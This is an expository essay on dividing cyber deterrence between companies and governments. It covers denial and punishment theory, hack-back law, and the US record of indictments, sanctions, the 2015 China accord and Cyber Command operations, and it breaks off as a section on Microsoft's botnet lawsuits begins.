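# Dividing deterrence between companies and governments, from cyberattacks to attacks on AI

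## What denial and punishment are, and who may use them

Deterrence means persuading someone not to do something by convincing them that they would lose more than they would gain. Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when the aim was to prevent a nuclear strike or a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Since about 2010, governments and companies have tried to apply it to attacks on computer networks. In the United States, and with variations elsewhere, companies own and defend most of the networks, while governments punish the people who break in.

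That arrangement developed around bank records, trade secrets and power grids. It now also covers artificial intelligence, largely by default, because private companies hold most of the leading models. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It requires no break-in, because a customer with an ordinary account can ask questions and keep the answers.

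### Snyder's distinction and Nye's additions

In *Deterrence and Defense*, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder (1961) separated two ways of deterring an enemy. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, hard to carry out or of little use if it succeeds. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker afterwards. For Snyder, denial meant forces that could stop an enemy from taking territory, and punishment meant nuclear retaliation, as Yamashita recounts in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. The terms are now used more broadly. Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank, gives both sanctions and retaliatory airstrikes as examples of punishment. This broader use fits Snyder's own view. *Reimagining Deterrence* (De Spiegeleire, Holynska and colleagues, 2018) quotes a passage in which he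 wrote that deterrence does not have to depend on military force.

He also distinguished defence, which reduces what an enemy can do, from deterrence, which influences what the enemy intends to do. A firewall that stops an intruder is defence, and it deters only if other intruders hear of it, or guess that it exists, and stay away. Successful deterrence is hard to measure because the evidence is attacks that never took place.

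Snyder thought denial could be a more believable threat than punishment if the defender had strong forces, and *State of Deterrence by Denial* quotes his reason. If deterrence fails, a defender with a capable army will want to use that army anyway. An enemy may well doubt that anyone would order a nuclear reprisal, because it invites another in return. Similarly, a company that has already secured its servers has little left to decide when an intruder arrives, but a government must decide each time whether to impose sanctions and accept the damage to its other dealings with the sanctioned country.

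Snyder said that denial and punishment overlap. The American troops in Cold War Berlin provided some denial, though they could mount only a rudimentary defence. But a Soviet attack would have killed some of them, which made an American reprisal more likely. Network defences can also serve both purposes. The logs that help a company remove an intruder also help the police identify them.

Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, adapted the scheme to computer networks in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). He kept punishment and denial and added entanglement and norms. (A report from Sandia National Laboratories uses the same four.) Entanglement deters when a successful attack would also hurt the attacker. A Chinese attack that brought down the American power grid would damage an economy that China's own is tied to, so China has a reason to hold back even if nobody could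 stop the attack and nobody would retaliate. North Korea has few ties to the world economy, so it has much less to lose. Norms deter because a state that breaks a widely shared rule, such as one against attacking civilian infrastructure in peacetime, damages its reputation with other states.

Purists object that entanglement and norms are not deterrence. Nye regards this as mainly a dispute about words, and he seems right, since what matters is whether the attack happens. A more serious limit is that entanglement offers little protection against quiet theft, because copying a company's designs does not bring down the economy that the thief's own country trades with.

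Nye's four means differ in how far they depend on attribution, which is establishing who carried out and who directed an attack. Punishment needs attribution and norms need some of it, but denial works without it, just as a lock keeps out a burglar whose name nobody knows. Attribution is slow and sometimes wrong. When thieves took 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had traced the theft to a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Doubts about attribution pushed early American strategy towards denial. In 2010 William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, said that deterrence would have to rest more on denying attackers any benefit than on retaliation. The Pentagon's 2015 strategy gave retaliation more weight.

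Nye himself thinks attribution comes in degrees and is often good enough for deterrence. A government can use spies and intercepted messages as well as traces in the network. The attacker can deny everything but doesn't know how much the government has found out.

### The attacker's calculation

Charles Glaser (2011), in *Deterrence of Cyber Attacks and U.S. National Security*, broke the attacker's decision into four components: the benefit of the attack, the chance of obtaining it, the cost that the defender will impose in return, and the chance that the defender really will impose it. With one more term, for what the attack costs to mount, they fit on a line. An attacker who weighs gains against losses will attack if

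pV − C > qS

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V the value of the prize, C the cost of attacking, q the chance of being punished and S the size of the punishment. Denial shrinks the left side and punishment enlarges the right. Companies mainly move p and C: they patch their software, restrict who can reach what, and make each attempt use up more of the attacker's time and tools. Governments mainly move q and S, through intelligence work and police cooperation on the one hand and indictments and sanctions on the other.

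Suppose, for example, that a company's secrets are worth $2 billion to a thief, who has a 30 percent chance (p) of getting them and must spend $50 million on the attempt. His expected gain is $600 million minus the $50 million cost, so the expected punishment, qS, must exceed $550 million to deter him. If the company halves his chance of success to 15 percent, his expected gain falls to $250 million, and any expected punishment above that will deter him. Halving p more than halves the punishment required because the attempt still costs him $50 million.

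But expected punishment is much smaller than the punishment itself. If the thief runs only a one in ten risk of punishment, S must exceed $5.5 billion to deter him in the original case, nearly three times the value of what he is stealing, and $2.5 billion with the better defences. No court is likely to extract such sums from a gang of hackers, though trade sanctions might cost a state as much. Deterring the thief by denial alone would be just as hard. The company would have to cut his chance of success to 2.5 percent, or make the attempt cost him $600 million.

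The inequality assumes that attackers keep the prize even if they are punished, which suits theft better than war. Yamashita gives an older formula, by the political scientist Alexander George, in which the aggressor enjoys the benefit only if no retaliation comes. That formula fits an invading army, which loses its conquests when the defenders drive it back. A thief who has copied a file, however, still has the copy after sanctions are imposed, so V in the inequality does not shrink as q rises, and punishment has to outweigh the whole expected prize.

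Real attackers make this calculation with their own guesses, not the defender's figures. Nye points out that different parts of one government can guess differently, so Iran's Revolutionary Guards may accept a risk that its foreign ministry would not. Brantly (2018), in *The Cyber Deterrence Problem*, observes that retaliation for a cyberattack may come weeks, months or years later, and that people discount distant penalties so steeply that the threat can become irrelevant. If the thief in the example counts a distant penalty at half its size, the penalty needed to deter the theft rises from $5.5 billion to $11 billion.

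Each attacker's q also depends on the other attackers. A government that cannot tell its attackers apart will tend to suspect the most aggressive one, which helps the others avoid blame. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* therefore treats deterrence as a problem with many players. It recommends hard retaliation when the evidence is clear and restraint when it is not, and warns that better attribution technology will not always improve deterrence.

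### Who may punish

Sterner (2011) described a temptation to treat attacks on companies as private matters that the police should handle, because the victims are commercial and the losses are nominally theirs. A company that sees an attack as a private matter might want to respond by breaking into the attacker's server and wiping it. When a company intrudes into an attacker's systems without government authority, it is usually called hack back.

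In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids victims of hacking to strike back. The Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation and take information from it, or to damage it with malicious code. It exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but not retaliation by victims. A company that wipes a thief's server may therefore commit the same offence as the thief. This is usually so even if the server is abroad, because the Act covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications. Many other countries have comparable laws. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which forty-nine states had ratified when Nye wrote, requires its members to make unauthorised access a crime.

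International law also restricts who may strike back. A state wronged by another state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would ordinarily be unlawful, such as disabling a server on the other state's territory. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles, the usual statement of these rules, give this right only to states. They also require the response to be proportionate to the injury and aimed at ending the wrong, so strictly speaking even a state may not use countermeasures simply to punish. A company has no such right of its own, and if a government instructs a company to attack, the attack legally counts as the government's.

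These rules have practical grounds. Attackers route their traffic through other people's machines, often in several countries, so a company that strikes back at the last machine in the chain may hit a bystander. Even governments misjudge who is behind an attack. In 1998, during a period of tension with Iraq, intruders entered more than 500 American military, research and university systems, and officials at first thought a hostile state was responsible. According to Brantly, the intruders were two teenagers in California, with guidance from an Israeli hacker.

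Retaliation through the network is hard to do well. According to Brantly, the retaliating state needs proof of who attacked it, a target of comparable worth, and a tool built for that target, preferably with access arranged in advance. The target's owner may patch or replace the machine in the meantime. Martin Libicki argued in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, a 2009 RAND monograph, that a method that works once may fail the next time because the victim has learned of the flaw. Intelligence services can sometimes meet Brantly's conditions, but few companies could. A US government memorandum of August 2026 nevertheless lets some companies try against foreign criminals.

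Companies can lawfully punish attackers in several ways. They can sue, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows victims to claim damages. Nye also mentions proposals for companies to sue foreign firms that profit from their stolen secrets. Companies can name the attacker publicly or refuse service, which hurts an attacker who depends on their products. They can also publish the attacker's code, even if nobody knows who the attacker is. Once other defenders have patched the flaw it exploited, the tool is worthless, and if the flaw was previously unknown, the attacker has lost something expensive. According to Nye, some companies prefer to do nothing because they fear reprisals against their business or find it cheaper to write off the loss.

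Governments also do a good deal of denial. They defend their own networks and join companies in taking down criminal sites. They can also set minimum security standards for private networks and require companies to report attacks. Some measures both punish and deny. If the US International Trade Commission bars imports made with stolen trade secrets, another of the proposals that Nye lists, the ban punishes the exporter and also makes the theft less useful, which is denial. The division between companies and governments is therefore only a tendency, except where the law forbids companies to hack back.

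That one firm line matters most against the strongest attackers. Nye thinks good defences can stop most unskilled intruders and can deter criminals by raising their costs. But he expects the military and intelligence services of a major power, given time and effort, to get through most defences. A company may lower p against them, but it can hardly count on reaching the example's 2.5 percent. The rest of the deterrent has to come from q and S, where the most a company can lawfully do is sue, publish what it knows and close accounts.

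## How governments have punished hackers who attack companies, 2010 to 2025

The American government first publicly charged a foreign state's hackers in 2014. It added sanctions in 2015 and, from 2018, acknowledged offensive cyber operations, in which a government covertly enters or damages someone else's computers. Other governments started later and have done less, so the record is mostly American. Each of these measures should raise the chance of punishment (q), its size (S) or both in the attacker's inequality.

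### The 2014 indictment

In May 2014 federal prosecutors charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, with stealing secrets from American companies, including Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and Alcoa. According to *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020), these were the first public American charges to allege outright that a foreign state was involved in hacking. The officers belonged to Unit 61398. Mandiant, a security firm that FireEye later bought, had published a detailed account of the unit's thefts in February 2013. *Redline Drawn* (FireEye, 2016) suggests that such exposure gave the American government the political support to confront Beijing openly.

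The charges did little to punish the officers, because China shelters them from arrest. They can no longer safely visit the United States or any country that might extradite them there. The Chinese government complained that the indictment endangered cooperation between the two countries. Chinese hacking of companies began to fall within months, for reasons that remain disputed.

A less famous case may have worried Beijing more. In June 2014 Canadian police, at the request of the United States, arrested Su Bin, a Chinese citizen who worked for a small aerospace firm. He had been telling military hackers in China which files about the C-17 transport plane and the F-35 fighter to steal. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's early cases against state hackers, later wrote that Su's arrest had a large impact on Chinese thinking. Unlike the five officers, Su was in custody, and he pleaded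 guilty in 2016.

### The Sony sanctions and Executive Order 13694

In November 2014 North Korean hackers broke into Sony Pictures Entertainment in revenge for *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong-un. They stole emails and employees' personal data, leaked some of it and wrecked about 70 percent of the studio's computers. Sony dropped the cinema opening and released the film mainly online.

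U.S. officials had no settled view on whether to punish a foreign state on behalf of Sony, a film studio. Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Playbook for Digital Warfare*, reconstructs the argument they probably had. Sony had neglected basic security, so helping it might weaken other companies' reasons to protect themselves and oblige later presidents to respond to every break-in. But a foreign government had used sabotage to stop Americans from showing a film, and doing nothing might invite more such attacks.

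President Obama responded on 2 January 2015 by signing an order under which the Treasury sanctioned three North Korean entities and ten officials. Such sanctions freeze any property within American reach and forbid Americans to deal with those named. But North Korea was already isolated, and its government had little money in American banks to lose. Friedman, who has worked on financial crime at the Treasury and the Justice Department and thinks well of sanctions, concedes that the North Korean government seemed largely unmoved.

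North Korea's hackers then became more ambitious. In February 2016 they tried to steal more than $1 billion from banks and succeeded in stealing $81 million that belonged to Bangladesh's central bank. In May 2017 they released WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. The United States charged and sanctioned one of the programmers, Park Jin Hyok, in September 2018, almost four years after the attack on Sony. The regime has since placed IT workers in American businesses to defraud them. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* announces sanctions on ten more people and one entity for helping. Sanctions may have made theft more attractive, because a government with little access to foreign banks has more use for stolen money.

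The Sony sanctions applied only to North Korea. Executive Order 13694, which Obama signed on 1 April 2015, let the Treasury freeze the assets of hackers anywhere abroad if their attacks significantly threatened American security, foreign policy or the economy. It covered attacks on critical infrastructure, major disruption of computer networks, and the theft of money, trade secrets or personal data for commercial gain. It also covered companies that knowingly received or used stolen trade secrets. This provides some deterrence by denial as well as by punishment, because a company that uses a stolen design could lose access to American banks.

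Obama did not attach a list of sanctioned people to the order until December 2016, when he extended it to cover election interference. In 2017 Congress doubted that President Trump would hold Russia to account, so it made some cyber sanctions mandatory, by votes of 419 to 3 in the House and 98 to 2 in the Senate.

By early 2022 the US Treasury had imposed cyber-related sanctions on close to 200 people and companies from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Soesanto (2022) found in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* that none of the four countries had discernibly reduced its activity against the United States. The European Union created cyber sanctions in 2019 and first used them in 2020, also without visible effect. The British government admitted in its 2022 cyber strategy that its approach, including sanctions, did not yet seem to have fundamentally changed how attackers viewed the risks.

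### The 2015 accord between Obama and Xi

Executive Order 13694 may have had its greatest effect before the Treasury sanctioned anyone under it. In August 2015, the American press reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals over commercial hacking. In September, a week before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Obama told business leaders that he was preparing measures that would significantly strain relations with China unless the two countries resolved the matter. Shortly before the visit, China arrested some hackers from a list the American government had supplied. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, called the arrests an obvious response to the threat.

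On 25 September the two presidents agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. Both sides remained free to spy on each other's governments and armed forces. The agreement is the best available test of whether punishment works, because the United States had made a specific threat about a specific kind of theft, and a company was already counting the break-ins.

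In June 2016, the security company FireEye published a count of intrusions by groups it suspected of working from China or for its interests. It had found 262 intrusions by 72 such groups since early 2013, with 182 of the intrusions in the United States and 80 in other countries. Its analysts used the firm's investigations for clients, its monitoring of their networks and data sent back by its security products. They counted an intrusion only if someone had entered a victim's network from outside. They judged where a group was based by combining clues such as its tools, its working hours and the language settings in its code.

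FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the number of intrusions under way fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. An intrusion that lasted a year appears in twelve of these monthly figures.

Victims often discover a break-in months or years late, and the national-security blog emptywheel objected that FireEye's recent figures might rise as more of them called the firm in. Late discovery would certainly affect the last few months of the count, but it is a weaker explanation for the whole decline. The decline began two years before FireEye published, so victims had had more time to discover the earlier intrusions. If the true number in May 2016 was still 70, FireEye must have missed more than nine in ten. The firm also had no commercial reason to exaggerate the fall. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity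 firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that FireEye cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, as its investigations became smaller and shorter.

It is much harder to say why the number fell. FireEye's graph shows the decline starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord, so the accord cannot have started it. The threat of sanctions also came too late, since Obama did not sign Executive Order 13694 until April 2015. The threat is a more plausible cause of the arrests and the promise in late summer 2015, and of a further drop in intrusions just before Xi's visit. But FireEye's analysts thought that drop might have happened because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity while Xi was in Washington.

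The timing of the charges against the five officers and the arrest of Su Bin could explain the decline, but so could that of changes inside China. Since taking power in late 2012, Xi had been punishing officials and soldiers who used state resources for their own ends, which would have discouraged army hackers from stealing for private customers. In February 2014 he took personal charge of a new body for internet security. The formal reorganisation of the army, which put its hackers under a new Strategic Support Force, came only on 31 December 2015, about eighteen months after the decline began.

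If American pressure was the main cause of the decline, intrusions should have fallen faster in the United States than elsewhere. FireEye's graph doesn't show whether they did, because it combines victims in all the countries. The evidence from two groups is mixed. One stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014 but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan, which suggests a decision specifically about the United States. Another attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States until June 2016 and did not even change its tools. FireEye's Kevin Mandia, in a report carried by NDTV, said the threat of sanctions was one of several causes that had all contributed.

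Some of the decline may have come from a change of method. FireEye described the remaining Chinese activity as smaller in volume but more focused, and still successful. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, over a twelve-year campaign. The hackers had broken into managed service providers, companies that run computer systems for hundreds of other businesses. An intruder can reach many firms through one provider without breaking into each of them, so the number of break-ins could fall even if losses did not.

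Theft continued after the accord. According to a later American indictment, which Soesanto quotes, hackers installed malware at an aircraft servicing company in New Jersey about a month after Xi's promise, and later stole its data on fire-suppression systems. By late 2017 American researchers were reporting that Chinese theft of trade secrets had increased again, and some thought the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security. After the charges of December 2018, the American government formally accused China of breaking the accord, and twelve allies publicly condemned China's behaviour.

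The evidence suggests that American pressure helped cause a lull of perhaps three years in one kind of theft. Punishment did not end the theft, and China kept its promise for not much longer than the American threat lasted. After Su's arrest, American prosecutors unsealed no new case against a Chinese hacker until August 2017, more than three years later. The hacking resumed before the first American tariffs of 2018, so it cannot have been China's response to the trade war.

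### What criminal charges accomplish

Between 2014 and 2019 the United States unsealed at least 24 criminal cases over hacking or online influence campaigns in which a foreign state was, or probably was, involved. Hinck and Maurer compiled these cases and found 195 counts against 93 people. Seven cases concerned China, seven Iran, six Russia, three Syria and one North Korea. Only five or six of the people charged, or 6 percent, had been arrested. No American ally had publicly brought comparable charges when the study appeared.

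Most of the accused stay in countries that will not extradite them. When they do travel, prosecutors need to have charges ready. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers who had come to spy on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the Netherlands expelled them. Hinck and Maurer think one likely reason for the expulsion is that the United States had not prepared sealed charges that would have let it request their extradition. Preparing charges is slow because prosecutors need evidence they can show in court, and intelligence agencies are often unwilling to reveal how they got theirs. One indictment unsealed in 2018, for example, concerned hacking from 2011 to 2015.

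If charges were meant only to deter, these would be poor results. Hinck and Maurer conclude that charges do not appear to penalise states enough to make them stop. Carlin similarly said of his own programme that criminal action alone was never the strategy (FCW, *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle*, 2019).

Charges can serve several other purposes. They make attribution more believable, because prosecutors have to persuade a grand jury or a judge and be ready to prove the case at trial. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack in 2014 without naming anyone, some outside experts doubted it. The US government can also use charges to respond to companies that want it to act. Iranian hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic between 2011 and 2013, the banks pressed for a public response, and prosecutors charged seven Iranians in March 2016. The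 government can also coordinate charges with allies, as it did in October 2018, when it timed an indictment of seven Russian officers to coincide with public accusations by Britain and the Netherlands. Hinck and Maurer argue that, over the longer term, charges show which acts the United States considers unacceptable.

The study puts most weight on disruption, which means taking away an attacker's servers, domains, accounts or money so that attacks stop or slow down. Charges give police a legal basis for seizing them, and the technical details in an indictment help other companies recognise the same intruders. Charges can also frighten the private hackers whom states hire, who have more to fear than an officer in Moscow if they live in a country that will arrest them. Russian intelligence officers used criminals to break into Yahoo, and one of the criminals, Karim Baratov, was living in Canada.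 Canadian police arrested him, and an American court sentenced him to five years in prison.

In November 2017, prosecutors unsealed charges against three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese company whose staff hacked for profit and apparently for the Ministry of State Security. The company disbanded a month later. Soesanto credits an anonymous group called Intrusion Truth, which had published the hackers' identities that spring, and he calls this the most resounding success of public attribution. Both the charges and the publication may have contributed. If Soesanto is right, people outside government drove a state's contractor out of business just by publishing what they knew, which companies can also lawfully do.

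Charging hackers also has drawbacks. Charges can reveal how American agencies gather intelligence, and Russia has imposed sanctions on Justice Department officials in retaliation for an arrest. Once prosecutors routinely charge hackers, a decision not to bring charges can look like permission. Hinck and Maurer also mention an experiment in Israeli day-care centres, in which fining parents for collecting their children late made lateness more common because the parents treated the fine as a price. A government might similarly accept that a few of its hackers can no longer travel freely, and continue its attacks.

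### Cyber Command's operations

In 2018 the United States began to use its military hackers more freely. Congress authorised the Defense Department to take proportionate action in foreign networks against continuing campaigns by Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, adopted a doctrine called persistent engagement, which Richard Harknett, Emily Goldman and Michael Fischerkeller had developed over the previous two years.

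Their argument starts from a difference between nuclear weapons and computer networks. A nuclear power can threaten a terrible response and then wait, because its enemy hardly ever attacks. In computer networks, states are in constant contact, systems keep changing as people install and patch software, and an attacker who fails today can try again tomorrow. Threats of later punishment have little effect in these conditions, so they conclude that the United States should operate inside foreign networks continuously and obstruct attackers before they reach American ones. Attackers who have to keep repairing their own servers have less time to attack other people's, even if they still want to.

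The first well-known operation was against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as ordinary Americans on social media to influence elections. Prosecutors had charged the company and thirteen people in February 2018, but its campaign continued. In October they charged the wider programme's accountant over activity up to that month. Around the midterm elections that November, Cyber Command temporarily disrupted the company. Cyber Command also sent messages to people working for Russian military intelligence to let them know it could identify them. The Internet Research Agency later recovered, as did TrickBot, a criminal network that Cyber Command attacked in 2020.

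REvil, a Russia-based gang that locked companies' files and demanded ransoms, is closer to the kind of attacker that most companies face. It attacked the meat producer JBS in 2021, and Soesanto dates Cyber Command's operation against the gang to September of that year. REvil's sites went offline in October, and in January 2022 Russia's security service announced that it had arrested several members at the US government's request. REvil therefore lost more than the Internet Research Agency did, but the operation alone did not cause all of its losses, because the gang also lost its own government's protection, at least for a time.

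Soesanto notes that the publicly known operations do not look much like the theory of persistent engagement, which calls for continuous pressure wherever the adversary goes. Cyber Command timed them to stop a particular campaign or protect a particular election. Secret operations may match the theory better, but nobody outside the government can check. He is also unsure whether such operations discourage attackers or make them angrier.

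Leaking hackers' tools also risks prompting them to build better ones. In 2019 someone, possibly the CIA, leaked the tools of an Iranian group known as Oilrig. The group had to replace much of what it used, and it then produced a series of new tools, some of them better hidden than the old ones.

### Salt Typhoon and the trade truce

Security researchers gave the name Salt Typhoon to a group of Chinese hackers who spent years inside the networks of American and foreign telecommunications companies. The group also entered the network of one American state's Army National Guard. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, a Chinese company it accused of direct involvement with the group.

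The Trump administration promised to be tougher on state hackers and planned to sanction China's Ministry of State Security itself. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the administration had halted the plan. According to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025), the United States had agreed in a deal on 30 October not to impose 100 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, and China had agreed to hold off on export licensing for rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. New sanctions might have wrecked the truce. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) concluded that striking back at Chinese hackers mattered less to the administration than managing trade with Beijing. Officials held back again in June 2026, delaying export restrictions on the AI company DeepSeek and others, according to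 Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

Diplomacy had limited punishment before. Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian who admitted to hacking an engineering company in Vermont, was one of the few defendants the United States had in custody. Obama gave him a conditional pardon during the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. That may well have been a sensible trade, since a nuclear agreement is worth more than one hacker's sentence. But the people who decide whether to punish an attack on a company also have to manage the rest of the relationship with the attacker's country, so the company's losses are only one consideration.

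The economic ties that Nye expected to restrain China also make Washington hesitate to punish it. Sanctions on North Korea do the United States little harm but have few targets left, while sanctions on China could hurt, so the United States is reluctant to use them. To the extent that the threat of sanctions worked in 2015, it did so because Beijing believed Obama would accept the damage to relations. The reports of December 2025 would have given a Chinese official good reason to lower his estimate of q.

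### Did deterrence fail, or did nobody try it?

Soesanto attributes the failure partly to the idea of deterrence itself. He argues that scholars borrowed it from nuclear strategy and other fields without knowing how hackers work or how their superiors make decisions. Economic ties did not keep China to the 2015 accord, sanctions had no visible effect, and disrupted groups came back. Harknett and Fischerkeller say that indictments, sanctions and public shaming are all weak punishments, and that adding more of them does not produce a strong one.

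Others argue that governments have never punished hackers consistently enough to test whether punishment deters them. *Beyond Denial* (2025), a Microsoft-funded paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, treats the steady stream of smaller attacks as a sign that past efforts were limited or incomplete. It compares deterrence with ordinary policing, where police keep enforcing the law even though nobody expects crime to stop altogether. It recommends that governments decide which acts they most want to prevent and what they are really prepared to do about each, and then act together.

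Crime figures support part of this. *To Catch a Hacker*, by Third Way, another Washington think tank, puts arrests at less than 1 percent of reported computer crimes in the United States. In 2016, police made an arrest and referred the case for prosecution in about 18 percent of property crimes and 46 percent of violent crimes. If the chance of punishment is 1 percent, the penalty needed to deter the thief in the earlier example rises from $5.5 billion to $55 billion. Other punishments are possible, but few thieves face them.

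Inconsistent punishment of states may be hard to fix, however. The Stimson researchers themselves explain that governments avoid severe penalties for espionage because they spy too and do not want to suffer the same penalties. In the cases that Hinck and Maurer collected, the United States charged nobody with the 2015 theft of more than 21 million people's records from the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employees' files. All the US cases against Chinese hackers in their study involved economic espionage, which the United States says it does not practise. Salt Typhoon does not fit that category, because it tapped foreign telephone networks, as many intelligence services would like to do. Trade also gives the United States a reason to hold back. If these interests are permanent, it is true but not very useful to say that punishment would work if governments applied it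 consistently.

The Stimson argument is strongest for criminals and for acts that few states would defend, such as sabotaging hospitals or stealing designs to benefit a commercial rival. Even in these cases, consistency might not be enough. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found that successful and far-reaching disruption of criminal networks has little long-term effect on organised crime as a whole. North Korea has also kept attacking despite repeated sanctions, criminal charges and public accusations since 2015.

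### Counting attacks that did not happen

A list of attacks cannot settle whether punishment deters hackers, because it includes only the cases in which deterrence failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* describes 30 campaigns that the American government attributed to states and 30 attacks that it attributed to criminals between 2012 and 2024. The list omits any hacker who decided against breaking into a company because of what happened to Su Bin, so it makes punishment look less effective than it may have been.

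Governments can also mistake an absence of severe attacks for proof that deterrence works. In 2018 the State Department declared that the United States was in a strong position to deter cyberattacks serious enough to count as a use of force, and set the continued absence of such attacks as a goal. *Why does cyber deterrence fail, and when might it succeed?* (Uribe, Bonin and colleagues, 2020) suggests that states appear to stay below that level on purpose, because they can gain strategic advantages without giving the victim grounds for a military response. If so, the threat of retaliation may be keeping attacks small. But attackers may also never have needed larger ones, or may be saving their access to power grids and telephone networks for a war. Soesanto points out that when an enemy does nothing and nobody knows why, the inaction is not evidence that a threat worked.

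Better evidence would come from a threat that began on a known date and covered only some targets, so that a researcher could count intrusions against covered and uncovered targets before and after it. If attacks declined only against the covered targets, improved defences and changes in the attacker's own government would be less likely explanations. The 2015 accord came close to providing such a test, because it covered commercial secrets but not government ones, and the sanctions threat concerned American victims but not, for example, Indian ones. FireEye had data on victims in both countries but published only the combined monthly totals.

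## How companies moved from defending networks to disrupting attackers, 2010 to 2025

Four years before American prosecutors charged the five Chinese officers, Google had to decide for itself how to respond to hackers it believed were working from China.

### Google and the Aurora intrusions

In mid-December 2009 Google discovered that intruders had entered its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. Security researchers named the campaign Operation Aurora. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed the attack on 12 January and reported that the intruders had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. One of their main goals was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. They reached only two Gmail accounts, where they could see subject lines and account details such as the creation date.

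Google strengthened its own systems, began warning the other companies and took its evidence to the American authorities. According to The New York Times' *After Google's Stand on China, U.S. Treads Lightly* (2010), Google's engineers also went after the intruders, gaining access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source of the attack. They found traces there of attacks on at least 33 other companies, including Adobe and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. The newspaper does not explain how they got in. If they had no permission, they did roughly what the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids, though prosecutors never publicly charged anyone at Google.

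The evidence pointed to mainland China, and the scale of the operation suggested a government, but the engineers admitted that they could not prove it. Google still had one lawful way to punish the Chinese government, which was to stop censoring its Chinese search engine. It announced that it would do so even if that meant closing the search engine, and in March 2010 it began sending mainland users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. The decision also hurt Google, which gave up most of its search business in the country with the most internet users.

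Any harsher response was up to the US government, which did little. In the first days, President Obama said nothing in public about the intrusion. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton raised it with a Chinese diplomat, and an official promised a formal protest. The New York Times attributed this caution to the lack of firm proof. *More Details on the Chinese Attack Against Google* (Schneier, 2010) notes that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, helped Google analyse the attack.

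The government may have had its own reasons for keeping quiet. Datamation's *China's Aurora Attack Was Really a Counterespionage Effort* describes a later Washington Post report, citing unnamed officials, that the hackers had reached a database of people under American surveillance, apparently to learn which Chinese agents the Americans were watching. If so, Google had been guarding a counterintelligence secret as well as its customers' email, and it was in no position to judge how the country should respond to the loss.

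### Rosenzweig's plan for sharing the work

In *The Organization of the United States Government and Private Sector* (2010), Paul Rosenzweig, a lawyer who had served in the Department of Homeland Security, tried to work out how to divide responsibility for cybersecurity between companies and the government. He thought the market would never produce enough security, because a company's customers often bear the losses when it neglects its defences. Companies also hide their weaknesses from the government, while intelligence agencies don't tell companies what they know about attackers. The government could solve this by monitoring private networks itself, but he expected privacy objections to make that politically impossible.

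Rosenzweig proposed that Congress charter a non-profit Cybersecurity Assurance Corporation to provide deterrence by denial. It would be modeled on the American Red Cross, with directors from government and business. It would hold secret information supplied by both, assess threats, and run systems that detect and block intrusions. Private control would guard against government abuse, and an inspector would audit how the corporation handled personal data. Rosenzweig left open whether companies would have to join.

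He wanted to leave punishment to the government. A committee under the National Security Council would list possible responses before an attack came, from public shaming and sanctions to military strikes, and test them in war games. A network may need defending within milliseconds, but retaliation can wait, because its purpose is to persuade the attacker not to try again. He therefore wanted people to decide on retaliation, and to decide slowly, wherever possible. Automated trading had just knocked about 1,000 points off the Dow Jones index in under ten minutes, and he feared that automated retaliation might start a "flash war" in the same way.

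But Rosenzweig thought the existing division was unfair to companies. Almost anything they did outside their own networks risked breaking the law. If the attacker was a foreign state, a company might even violate the Neutrality Act, which forbids Americans to wage private war on countries at peace with the United States. The government, meanwhile, was not defending companies. If it could not or would not defend them, he found it "deeply problematic" to stop them from using whatever tools they had.

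Congress never created the corporation. By the time Rosenzweig wrote, however, Microsoft had found a lawful way to act beyond its own network.

### How Microsoft sues a botnet

A botnet is a group of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The computers receive instructions from command servers, which they often find by looking up domain names. Removing those names stops the instructions but leaves the computers infected.

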